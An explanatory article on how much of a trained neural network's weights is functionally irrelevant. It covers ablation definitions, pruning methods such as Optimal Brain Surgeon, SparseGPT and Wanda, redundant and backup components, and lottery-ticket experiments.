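# How Much of a Trained Neural Network's Weights Is Functionally Irrelevant Noise

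## What it means for a weight to do nothing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training starts the weights at random values and changes them a little at a time until the function does well on a set of examples. Researchers have long known that the trained network has more weights than it needs. Deleting many of them, or rounding them all coarsely, often barely changes average performance, so a large share of the weights looks like noise. It is hard to say how large because "noise" and "does nothing" have several reasonable meanings, which give different fractions for the same network.

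Engineers care about the fraction of weights that do nothing because smaller networks cost less to run. The fraction also matters in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that many parameters take no part in the computation and can hide the structure of the rest. A method that splits a network's weights into mechanisms has to account for every weight. If half of the weights are noise, the method will either set that half aside correctly or wrongly describe it as part of the mechanisms.

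Most weights are in matrices. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the entries of the matrix are the weights. Between matrices, the network applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart a small language model with four layers and about 67 million weights. About 28 million of those weights are in 24 matrices, and the rest are in the table that converts tokens (words or pieces of words) into lists of numbers and back. Some of the 24 matrices form attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and others form MLP blocks, which work on each position separately.

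### Measuring a change

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. The 67-million-weight model has a loss of 2.71 nats, so it typically gives the right token a probability of about 7%. If it assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary, its loss would be 10.8 nats.

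Loss is a poor measure of whether a weight matters, because two networks can have the same loss but make different predictions. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.8 on one text and 0.2 on another. If changing some weights swaps these two probabilities, the average loss stays the same, but the model behaves differently on both texts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference. It compares the original probabilities p with the new ones q by the formula D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two agree on every token. Here it is 0.83 nats on each text. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues use the same principle in their "behavioral loss", which compares a changed network's outputs with the original network's outputs instead of the correct answers. They suggest KL divergence as the measure for language models.

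Ablation means removing part of a network, fully or partly, to see what changes. A part is functionally irrelevant if removing or changing it moves the network's outputs by no more than a stated tolerance on stated data. That definition has blanks in it. Before it yields any fraction, someone has to settle:

1. the data;
2. the tolerance;
3. what goes in place of the removed part (zero, an average, a random value);
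4. what happens to the other weights meanwhile, which may stay fixed, adjust, or go too;
5. the coordinates in which to count parts.

### Two functions with two weights each

The function f(x) = (a+b)x with a = b = 1 outputs 2x. Suppose the inputs are 1 and −1, equally often, and the allowed mean squared change in output is 0.01. Setting either weight to zero while keeping the other fixed halves the output, a mean squared change of 1, so both weights are essential by that test. But raising a by any amount t and lowering b by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, since (1+t) + (1−t) = 2. The direction a−b is therefore flat. At t = 1, b is zero and a is 2, so one weight can be removed if the other is adjusted to compensate.

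In f(x) = max(a,b)x, again with a = b = 1, setting either weight to zero leaves the output unchanged because the maximum is still 1, but setting both to zero makes the output zero for every x.

| How to count (inputs ±1, tolerance 0.01 unless stated) | Irrelevant share, (a+b)x | Irrelevant share, max(a,b)x |
|---|---|---|
| Zero each weight alone, other fixed | 0% | 100% |
| Zero as many as possible together, rest fixed | 0% | 50% |
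| Zero as many as possible, rest may adjust | 50% | 50% |
| Replace each weight alone with a random number from 0 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Count straight directions that are flat both ways | 50% | 0% |
| Measure how the volume of good settings shrinks | 50% | 50% |
| Zero as many as possible together, tolerance 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Zero as many as possible together, input always 0 | 100% | 100% |

Random replacement fails for the max function because any replacement above 1 takes over the output. The max function also has no flat line, because lowering a adds no error but raising it above 1 does. The settings that work perfectly therefore form a corner. The volume row uses the effective parameter count of Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues. For both functions, the area of settings with an error below ε shrinks in proportion to √ε. The area would shrink at the same rate if only one weight mattered, so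 the effective count is one out of two.

Each function needs only one number. Only two rows give 50% in both columns, the one that lets the other weight adjust and the one that measures volume. Both tests are harder to carry out on a large network than setting weights to zero.

### The same choices in real networks

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, contains something like the max function. When the model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help it produce "Mary". The margin between the scores of the right and wrong names is 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The paper also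 proves that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement that considers parts one at a time in the intact network.

Researchers dispute whether such backups are dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active in the intact network, where they counteract the parts they seem to replace, and that deleting those parts merely ends the counteraction. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the same GPT-2 circuit behaved this way. If they are right, the max function misrepresents these heads. The dispute makes little difference to counting, because in both accounts the small effect of a deletion understates what the deleted heads were doing.

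Weights can also matter individually even when removing them together has no effect. In f(x) = (1+a−b)x with a = b = 1, the two weights cancel, so removing both preserves the output but removing only one changes it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues count such a pair as important. They require the output to be preserved under every combination of full or partial removals among the parts they call unimportant, which is much stricter than requiring it only when all those parts are removed at once.

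The measured damage from removing a component depends heavily on what replaces its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the damage into deletion, which is the loss of the information the component carried, and spoofing, which is the confusion the replacement value itself causes later in the network. A replacement can spoof by making one input resemble another or by producing a combination that never occurred in training. To keep spoofing small, they search for the constant that does the least harm. For the median component in GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task, that constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the component's average value, and 17.7% as much as its value on another random input. So for a typical component on that task,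 most of the damage from zeroing is spoofing. The replacement also affects how much of the network appears irrelevant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more components had to stay to preserve the model's performance when the removed ones were replaced with zeros instead of averages.

Tolerances vary as much. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) measure how far they can compress language models before the loss rises by 0.5 nats, a threshold they chose because their curves bend there. In the 67-million-weight model, the loss was 2.84 after 27% of the training compute, 2.72 after 82%, and 2.71 at the end, so a rise of 0.13 nats would undo the improvement from the last 73% of the compute. The two papers use different models, so the conversion does not carry over exactly,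 but a tolerance of 0.5 nats can clearly hide much of the improvement from training. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues call the choice of cutoff an open problem and advise setting it to suit the question, for instance at the spread between networks trained from different random seeds.

A weight may have no effect on one input and be necessary on another. The part of a matrix that acts on directions absent from the input does nothing, and a ReLU that stays at zero passes on nothing from the weights that feed it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) calls parameter directions degenerate over a subset of the data if they can be ablated on those inputs. In the 67-million-weight model, the decomposition marks only about 2% of its active parts as needed at a typical position in the text. Different positions need different parts, so this doesn't mean that 98% of the model is noise.

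The remaining kind of redundancy comes from the choice of coordinates. An attention head multiplies its input by a matrix W_V and then by a matrix W_O, and only the product W_O·W_V affects the output. Inserting any invertible matrix M after W_V and its inverse before W_O leaves that product unchanged. In the 67-million-weight model, the two matrices of one head hold 196,608 weights, and M has 128 × 128 = 16,384 free entries. So one twelfth of those weights is redundant, in the same way as a−b in the sum function. This does not mean that any single entry of the original matrices can be removed on its own.

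Changing coordinates also affects how well deletion works. In *DenoiseRotator*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rotated the matrices of language models to concentrate importance in fewer entries without changing the outputs. They then deleted two of every four weights in LLaMA3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by 8.1 points without the rotation and by 3.4 with it. Both versions compute the same function before deletion, so the fraction of individual entries that can be removed depends partly on the coordinates used to write the matrices.

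### Five things that go by the name of noise

Some of the confusion comes from the word "noise", which can mean what is left of the random initialisation, unused parts, redundant copies, interference between features, or surplus numerical precision.

The most literal kind of noise is what remains of the random starting weights, and how much remains depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier from random weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every version fitted its training data almost perfectly. Adam, a common adaptive optimiser, cut the spread to about 4 points, and a well-tuned standard recipe removed it. These experiments varied only the scale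 of the starting weights. In language models, *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) detects traces of the particular random start after training on about 10 billion tokens, while *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the influence of the starting weights on the outputs fades between 10 billion and a trillion tokens. In all three cases, what remains of the starting weights affects the network's behaviour, even though it originated as noise.

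Unused parts are the clearest case of irrelevance, provided they stay unused on all the data that matters. Redundant copies do a real job, so only the surplus copies can be removed. Interference arises from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and affect one another to no purpose. Interference can be useless without being functionally irrelevant, because removing it would change the outputs, possibly for the better.

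Surplus precision means that a weight's last few binary digits are unnecessary, even if the weight itself is needed. Urdshals and colleagues derive a rough rule that the bits needed per weight grow as (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε). Here ε is the tolerated rise in loss, d is the number of weights, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which is half the effective count in the volume row above. When every weight matters independently, λ is d/2, so halving the tolerance requires another half a bit per weight, compared with a quarter of a bit for the sum function.

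Random-looking weights are not necessarily irrelevant. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then reset one layer at a time to the random values it had held before training. The network stayed accurate when any layer after the first was reset, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they used fresh random values from the same distribution. No statistical test of randomness could distinguish the original values from the fresh ones, yet the rest of the network had come to depend on the original values. It could do without the changes that training had made to any one of those layers. Experiments on larger networks also find weights that the network needs in the random-looking part of the weight matrices. Irrelevant weights don't have to look random, either. In the max function, the spare weight is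 an exact copy of the one the network uses.

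## Deleting individual weights

The most direct way to look for weights that do nothing is to set some of them to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. This is called pruning, and the share of weights at zero is called the sparsity. A pruning method scores every weight, deletes those with the lowest scores and, optionally, trains the remaining weights further. One-shot methods do this once, while gradual methods repeat it, deleting a few more weights each time. Most research has focused on how to score the weights, although retraining has a larger effect on how many can be deleted.

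### Estimating the damage in advance

Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss would take billions of runs on a large model. In 1989 LeCun, Denker and Solla published a shortcut called Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates the damage from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If δ is a list of small changes to the weights, the loss rises by about

ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i, and its off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ measures how changes to weights i and j interact. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, since otherwise training would still be moving the weights, so the first term drops out. Optimal Brain Damage also ignores the interactions. Deleting weight i means changing it by −wᵢ, which leaves the score

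½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

or half the curvature times the squared weight. A small weight in a steep direction can therefore matter more than a large weight in a flat one.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and colleagues published in 1993, keeps the interactions and adjusts the survivors to make up for the deletion. It looks for the change δ that sets weight m to zero and raises the loss as little as possible. The answer is

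δ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) × (column m of H⁻¹), at a cost of wₘ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₘₘ)

An example with two weights shows what the update does. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and the loss is half the mean squared change in that output. The entries of H are then averages of products of the inputs. Suppose also that x₁² averages 10, x₂² averages 1 and x₁x₂ averages 3, so the first input is usually about three times the second.

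| | Delete w₁ | Delete w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the deleted weight | 1 | 2 |
| Damage if the other weight stays fixed (Optimal Brain Damage) | 5 | 2 |
| Best new value of the other weight (Optimal Brain Surgeon) | w₂ = 5 | w₁ = 1.6 |
| Damage after that adjustment | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Deleting the larger weight does less damage than deleting the smaller one, because the larger weight's input is weak. In both cases, adjusting the remaining weight removes 90% of the damage, because either input nearly determines the other. If the inputs were exactly proportional, the adjustment would remove all of it, as in the earlier (a+b)x example. The damage from deleting both weights is 13, almost twice the sum of their separate scores, so adding up scores can badly underestimate the damage from deleting many weights.

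These formulas assume small changes, but deleting a weight may not be one. They also need H, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) revived the Optimal Brain Damage score for language models by approximating the diagonal of H with a running average of squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser already keeps.

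### Magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute size. This implicitly assumes equal curvature everywhere, and in the example above it deletes the wrong weight. It also works poorly when typical weight sizes differ between matrices. Jang and colleagues ranked all the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, in a single list by magnitude. At 70% sparsity, this removed nearly all the weights in some attention matrices and left others fairly dense. At 90% sparsity, after retraining, the magnitude-pruned model had a perplexity of 54.8 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 43.8 using the second-order score and the same training.

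*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made the Optimal Brain Surgeon update fast enough for very large models. It treats each layer separately and tries to keep each pruned matrix's outputs close to the originals on its usual inputs. The error in those outputs is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact for a single layer. Applying it optimally would still require a separate matrix inversion for every row. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the columns from left to right and compensating for each deleted weight only with weights further right in the same row, which lets all the rows share one sequence of inverses. It chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, scoring each weight by the error the formula gives for deleting it. Pruning OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, took under 4.5 hours.

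Wanda is even simpler. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input, and it doesn't adjust the weights that remain. In the two-weight example, the scores are √10 ≈ 3.2 and 2, so Wanda correctly deletes w₂. Squaring and halving these scores gives the Optimal Brain Damage scores, 5 and 2, so Wanda is in effect Optimal Brain Damage applied to the output of one layer. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, used it to delete half the weights of LLaMA-7B and got a perplexity of 7.26, compared with 17.29 for magnitude pruning and 5.68 for the intact model.

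### How much can go

The best-known figure comes from image classifiers. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), studies have found that magnitude pruning with retraining removes roughly 90% of a vision model's parameters without hurting accuracy. Frantar and Alistarh likewise call 90% "easily achievable" for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, but say that deleting more than half of its weights in whole columns is hard even with extensive retraining.

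The share of weights that can be deleted varies between tasks and even between layers of one network, so the 90% figure does not apply uniformly. Bonetta, Ribero and Cancelliere (2022), in *Regularization-based Pruning of Irrelevant Weights in Deep Neural Architectures*, trained ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a penalty that shrank weights whose slope was small. Whenever accuracy was above 75%, they deleted a fifth of the remaining weights. This removed 73.85% of the network's weights overall, but 29% of those in the first layer and 77% of those in the eighteenth. For recognising handwritten digits, their method and competing ones could delete nearly all of the 431,080 weights in a small classifier, which mostly shows how oversized that network was for the task.

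For language models, the most useful comparison applies different methods to the same model. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.47, or a loss of 1.70 nats. The last two rows use results from Jang and colleagues, and the rest use results from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A dash means the source gives no figure.

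| Method | What happens to the survivors | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | fixed | 1.07 | 5.86 | 9.12 | 9.91 | 9.08 | – |
| Wanda | fixed | 0.24 | 0.68 | 2.65 | 6.01 | 7.08 | 7.47 |
| ETAPS, no retraining | fixed | 0.42 | – | 1.42 | – | 4.44 | 6.90 |
| SparseGPT | adjusted layer by layer | 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.08 | 5.52 | 6.83 |
| ALPS | adjusted layer by layer | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 3.75 | – |
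| ETAPS | a few retrained on 67 million tokens | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.65 |
| Magnitude, then retraining | all retrained on 524 million tokens | – | – | 0.34 | – | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| BEST | all retrained on 524 million tokens | – | – | 0.32 | – | 0.75 | 0.90 |

ETAPS, by Randrianantenaina and colleagues, deletes weights in up to 32 rounds. It scores each weight by its size times its average absolute gradient, and retrains about 1% of the weights between rounds. BEST, by Jang and colleagues, uses 50 rounds and full retraining. ALPS, from 2024, solves the same layer-by-layer problem as SparseGPT, but more accurately.

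The fraction of weights that can be removed depends on how much increase in loss is tolerated. Among the levels tested in the table, it is about half at 0.25 nats, with or without retraining. At 0.5 nats, it is 50% without retraining, 60% after retraining on 67 million tokens, and 70% after retraining on 524 million. At 1 nat, the corresponding figures are 60%, 80% and 95%. No method in the table removes 50% of the weights with a loss increase under 0.1 nats. Magnitude pruning at 70% makes the model perform worse than assigning equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

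The increase in loss also depends on the test text. ETAPS retrains on C4, a collection of filtered web pages. At 50% sparsity, loss rises by 0.20 nats on Wikipedia text but only 0.12 on C4. All of these comparisons also make retraining look slightly better than it is, because the intact baseline model was not trained on the extra tokens.

The effect of deleting weights varies considerably between models. Deleting 50% of the weights with ETAPS raises the loss on WikiText-2 by only 0.02 nats for OPT-1.3B, but by 0.26 for the newer LLaMA-3.2-3B. Longer training probably explains part of that gap, since it leaves less unused capacity in the weights. Without retraining, some recent small models get much worse. *OPTIMA* (2025) reports that deleting 60% of the weights of one of Google's Gemma models with Wanda raised its perplexity from 14.2 to 90.5. That is an increase in loss of 1.85 nats, compared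 with 0.68 for LLaMA-2-7B.

Frantar and Alistarh found that larger models tolerate more deletion. They removed 60% of OPT-175B's weights, over 100 billion, with what they call a negligible rise in perplexity. The pattern is weaker in the LLaMA-2 family. Deleting 50% of the weights with Wanda raises the loss by 0.23 nats in the 7-billion-weight model, 0.20 in the 13-billion one and 0.24 in the 70-billion one, based on the perplexities in the paper that introduced Wanda.

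Deleting the same fraction of weights can also do more damage if the deletions have to follow a pattern. Some graphics chips run faster when exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B with Wanda under that rule raises its perplexity from 5.12 to 11.02, compared with 6.42 when half the weights are deleted without the rule. *UniPruning* (2025) reports that the rule lowers LLaMA-2-13B's average accuracy on six question-answering tests from 58.2% to 48.3% with Wanda, and to 51.2% with its own method.

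### Why language models seem more fragile than vision networks

Most of the gap between the 90% of weights that can be deleted from image classifiers and the 50% that can be deleted from language models comes from retraining. The older vision results included retraining, while one-shot pruning of language models omits it because it takes so much compute. Without retraining, magnitude pruning performs far worse than its historical reputation suggests. Frantar and Alistarh report that on OPT-175B it preserves accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapses beyond 30%. Even limited retraining helps considerably. At 90% sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, ETAPS has a perplexity of 463 without retraining, and about 21 when it can adjust at most 0.3% of the weights at any one time.

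How weights are scored is also part of the explanation. SparseGPT and Wanda score weights to preserve each layer's output rather than the model's final predictions, and Randrianantenaina and colleagues give the common explanation that errors from these local decisions accumulate as sparsity rises. Their own scores use gradients of the final loss. At 70% sparsity, with the surviving weights left unchanged, these scores reduce the increase in loss from Wanda's 2.65 nats to 1.42. At 90%, the increase is still 4.44 nats, so a better score alone is not enough to keep the model working.

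The measures of performance also differ. An image classifier keeps its accuracy as long as the right label remains the most probable, even if the other probabilities change, whereas perplexity changes whenever the probability of the right token does. Even so, a small rise in perplexity can accompany a large loss of ability. At 70% sparsity, BEST raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, only from 6.9 to 9.0, but the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.6% to 28.1%.

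Frantar and Alistarh note that language models also have a small number of highly sensitive "outlier features", positions in the internal lists of numbers where small errors do unusual harm. SparseGPT therefore doesn't force every column to lose the same share of its weights.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting one well-chosen weight out of billions can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the critical one, lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points, so size alone would not have identified the critical weight. A finding that 50% of weights can be removed applies to a carefully chosen 50%, because a random half would include the critical weight about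 half the time.

Importance varies less between whole matrices, but still by a lot. When ETAPS deleted half of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, with no fixed share per matrix, the matrix that computes attention queries in the first layer kept 0.7% of its weights, while one of the MLP matrices in the third layer kept 71.5%.

### Unused parts and duplicate parts

A weight may be deletable because the network never uses it, or because it duplicates something the network does use. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) separates these cases for units, which are individual neurons, each with many weights leading in and out. It calls a unit prunable if removing it barely changes the network's outputs, and redundant if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in the same layer.

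A unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose two units always have the same activity u, and the next layer should receive 2u from them. Their outgoing weights could be 6 and −4, which add up to 2. Deleting either unit would then leave −4u or 6u instead of 2u. Deleting one and resetting the other's weight to 2 would preserve the output, but a test that keeps the remaining weights fixed would miss this redundancy. Conversely, a unit with activity unlike any other's is prunable if its outgoing weight is zero, even though it is not redundant.

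Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size to see how prunability and redundancy grow with width. They measured prunability by how many randomly chosen units they could delete before 20% of the predicted labels changed. This tolerance is loose, and random deletion finds an average set of removable units, far from the best one. They measured redundancy by counting the independent directions of activity needed to explain 95% of the variance in each layer.

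In nearly every experiment, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both, so the share of surplus units tends to grow with width. That result held with and without standard methods for preventing overfitting. The number of surplus units also grew in networks that had memorised random labels, so their presence doesn't show that a network has learned anything general. Changing only the spread of the starting weights shifted the balance between prunable and redundant units, so two networks with similar accuracy can have different mixes of the two. The number of units that were not surplus also grew with width, but more slowly.

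### Parts that cover for each other

Redundancy can also exist between layers. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a later layer can respond when an earlier contribution is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer from a language model and found that another layer compensated for part of the loss. They saw this even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would therefore be an obvious possible cause of such backups.

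Parts of a network that look removable one at a time may not be removable together, as with the name-completion heads in GPT-2 small. Casper and colleagues likewise distinguish individual from joint prunability, and note that finding the largest set of units that can be removed together is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general.

Deleting weights in rounds partly solves the problem of weights that back each other up. After one is deleted, rescoring the remaining weights can reveal that its backup has become important, which scoring only once cannot do. Working in rounds helps only when a large share of the weights is deleted. Randrianantenaina and colleagues compared one-step and gradual deletion on LLaMA-2-7B, using the same amount of retraining. One-step deletion was slightly better at 50% sparsity (perplexity of 6.54 versus 6.66) but much worse at 90% (34.2 versus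 21.0). Four rounds were enough to get most of the improvement. They attribute the difference to the few weights they retrain being unable to repair the model after it loses 90% of its weights at once, but their experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of rescoring.

### What a pruning figure bounds

When the remaining weights are left unchanged, a pruning result gives a lower bound on how many weights can be deleted for a given increase in loss. Wanda shows that deleting a particular half of LLaMA-2-7B's prunable weights raises the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.24 nats. A larger set with the same effect may exist, since Wanda does not search every possible set. Some of the other half may also be unimportant. Some weights may be backups, and some may matter only for their sign or rough size, which a test that either keeps or deletes a weight cannot reveal.

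A figure obtained with retraining bounds how many weights a network needs to reach a given loss, but it is weak evidence about which of the original weights were noise. The clearest example is the magnitude row in the table. When Jang and colleagues deleted the smallest 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, perplexity rose from 5.47 to about 44,000, so those weights were clearly not all noise. Retraining on 524 million tokens brought perplexity back down to 7.72, almost as good as the 7.52 that their far more careful method reached. At that sparsity, with that much retraining, it hardly mattered which weights they deleted, because the remaining weights had adjusted to compensate.

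The amount and kind of retraining mattered much more than the choice of which weights to delete. BEST reached only 12.58 at the same sparsity after retraining on 67 million tokens of C4 instead of 524 million tokens from a broader collection.

Jang and colleagues also compared heavily pruned models with small intact ones. Deleting 90.5% of OPT-1.3B's weights raised its perplexity from 14.6 to 25.2. That is only a little better than the 27.6 of the intact OPT-125M, which has about as many weights as the pruned model has left. If the deleted weights had been noise, the pruned model's perplexity should have stayed close to 14.6. Similarly, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 12.0 with 67% of its weights deleted, compared with 12.9 for the intact half-billion-weight version.

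A later method may beat any pruning figure reported today. Jang and colleagues argue that the supposed ceiling of 50 to 70% sparsity for language models came from the low-compute methods researchers were using rather than from the models. They are clearly right about retrained networks. At 70% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity was 77 with Wanda (2023), 28 with SparseGPT (2023), 19 with ALPS (2024), and 11 and 7.5 with the two 2026 methods.

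Much less has changed for methods that do not adjust the remaining weights, which provide the most direct evidence of whether the deleted weights mattered. At 50% sparsity, Wanda still degrades the model least among the methods of this kind in the table. At 70%, ETAPS without retraining causes roughly half as much degradation as Wanda, so older scores missed some removable weights. But even with ETAPS, perplexity rises from 5.5 for the intact model to 22.5 on the same text.

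## Lottery tickets and masks learned over weights

Retraining after pruning normally continues from the values that the surviving weights have already learned. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, threw those values away too. They set every surviving weight back to the random number it had held before training, and the small network that remained could still learn the task. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it had in effect drawn a lucky set of starting weights. Their procedure has five steps:

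1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network fully.
3. Delete the smallest weights, usually a fifth of those that remain.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved starting values.
5. Train again with the deleted weights held at zero, then return to step 3.

After fifteen rounds of pruning, about 3.5% of the weights remain. A subnetwork is a winning ticket if it at least matches the full network's test accuracy without needing more training steps. The table lists the smallest winning tickets for several image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. Warmup means gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training.

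| Network | Task | Weights | Smallest share that matched the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 266,000 | 3.6% |
| Conv-2, Conv-4, Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 to 4.3 million | just over 2% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 1.5%, with warmup |
| ResNet-18 (small version) | CIFAR-10 | 271,000 | 11.8%, with warmup and a lower learning rate |

Moderately pruned tickets did better than the full networks. A LeNet ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and tickets from the three Conv networks were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate at their best pruning levels.

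A ticket's accuracy depended on its starting values as well as on which weights were kept. When Frankle and Carbin gave LeNet tickets new random values, accuracy fell below the full network's once about 21% of the weights remained. With the original values, this didn't happen until 2.9% remained. In VGG-19, the starting values made little difference until fewer than 20% of the weights remained.

The method had trouble with deeper networks, and at the usual learning rate of 0.1 it found no winning tickets in ResNet-18, even with warmup. Later work solved this by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from an early training step rather than from before training. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, report that subnetworks of ResNet-20 with 16.8% of the weights match the full network on CIFAR-10 when rewound to step 500 or later. Rewinding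 to a step past 2,000 brings almost no further benefit. The full network reaches 55% accuracy by step 400, on its way to 91.5%, so these tickets start from weights that are already substantially trained.

### A ticket is not the finished network

A winning ticket shows that a small network could have learned the task alone, but the other weights may still contribute to the trained dense network's output. For example, suppose f(x) = (a+b)x is trained to output 2x from random starting values a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Both weights have the same effect on the output, so gradient descent moves them by the same amount, to a = 0.9 and b = 1.1. The lottery ticket procedure deletes a, the smaller weight, resets b to 0.3, and trains it to 2. The ticket works perfectly with half the weights, even though a was supplying 45% of the dense network's output. LLaMA-2-7B was likewise using the smallest 70% of its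 weights, although retraining could make up for their loss.

Frankle and Carbin also suggest the stronger idea that gradient descent finds a well-initialised subnetwork inside the dense one and trains that. If so, the rest of the network might contribute mostly little. They say they did not test this. They did find that weights in tickets move further during training than other weights, which fits the idea. But this is fairly weak support, because the procedure keeps the weights that are largest at the end of training and so favours weights that grew.

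### What the starting values have to preserve

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested which properties of the starting weights matter for training in LeNet and the three Conv networks. For the weights that survived pruning, they drew new random starting values, shuffled the old ones within each layer, or replaced them all with a single constant per layer. Each change hurt training unless every weight kept its original sign, in which case the networks did about as well as with the original values. In these small networks, then, the exact sizes of the starting weights seemed to be noise as far as training was concerned.

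That conclusion did not hold when Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on a deeper network, ResNet-20, with rewinding. Combining the signs from step 500 with the sizes from before training did no better than using the untrained weights. Combining the sizes from step 500 with the signs from before training did substantially better, though not as well as using the step 500 weights unchanged. Shuffling the step 500 values within each layer removed the whole benefit of the first 500 steps, even though it preserved each layer's distribution exactly, so matching the distribution of the weights is not enough to replace them.

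Frankle and colleagues found that the weights could tolerate some random noise, which they measured in units of σ, the spread of each layer's starting weights. For tickets rewound to step 500, accuracy fell to the level of untrained weights only when the noise reached between 0.5σ and 1σ. Tickets rewound to step 2,000 still performed well at 1σ. Across all the shuffles, sign swaps and noise, larger disturbances generally went with lower accuracy (a correlation of about −0.7). The sign swaps fitted this pattern worst because they disturbed the weights by similar amounts but gave quite different accuracies, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

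Zhou and colleagues found that the values of the deleted weights matter. Holding those weights at zero during retraining worked clearly better than holding them at their random starting values, except at very high sparsity, where a network full of zeros has many dead connections. Zhou and colleagues suspected that training had already been shrinking most of these weights towards zero, and that deleting them completed the process. To check, they set a deleted weight to zero only if it had shrunk during training, and otherwise left it at its starting value. This worked as well as ordinary deletion at low sparsity and better at high sparsity, so deleting weights can be a way of training a network.

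### Masks that turn random weights into classifiers

If deleting weights is a kind of training, it might improve a network that has had no other training. Zhou and colleagues took the mask from a trained digit classifier and applied it to the same network's untrained weights. Accuracy rose from 10%, which is chance, to nearly 40%. A mask that kept only large weights whose signs had not changed during training raised accuracy to 80%.

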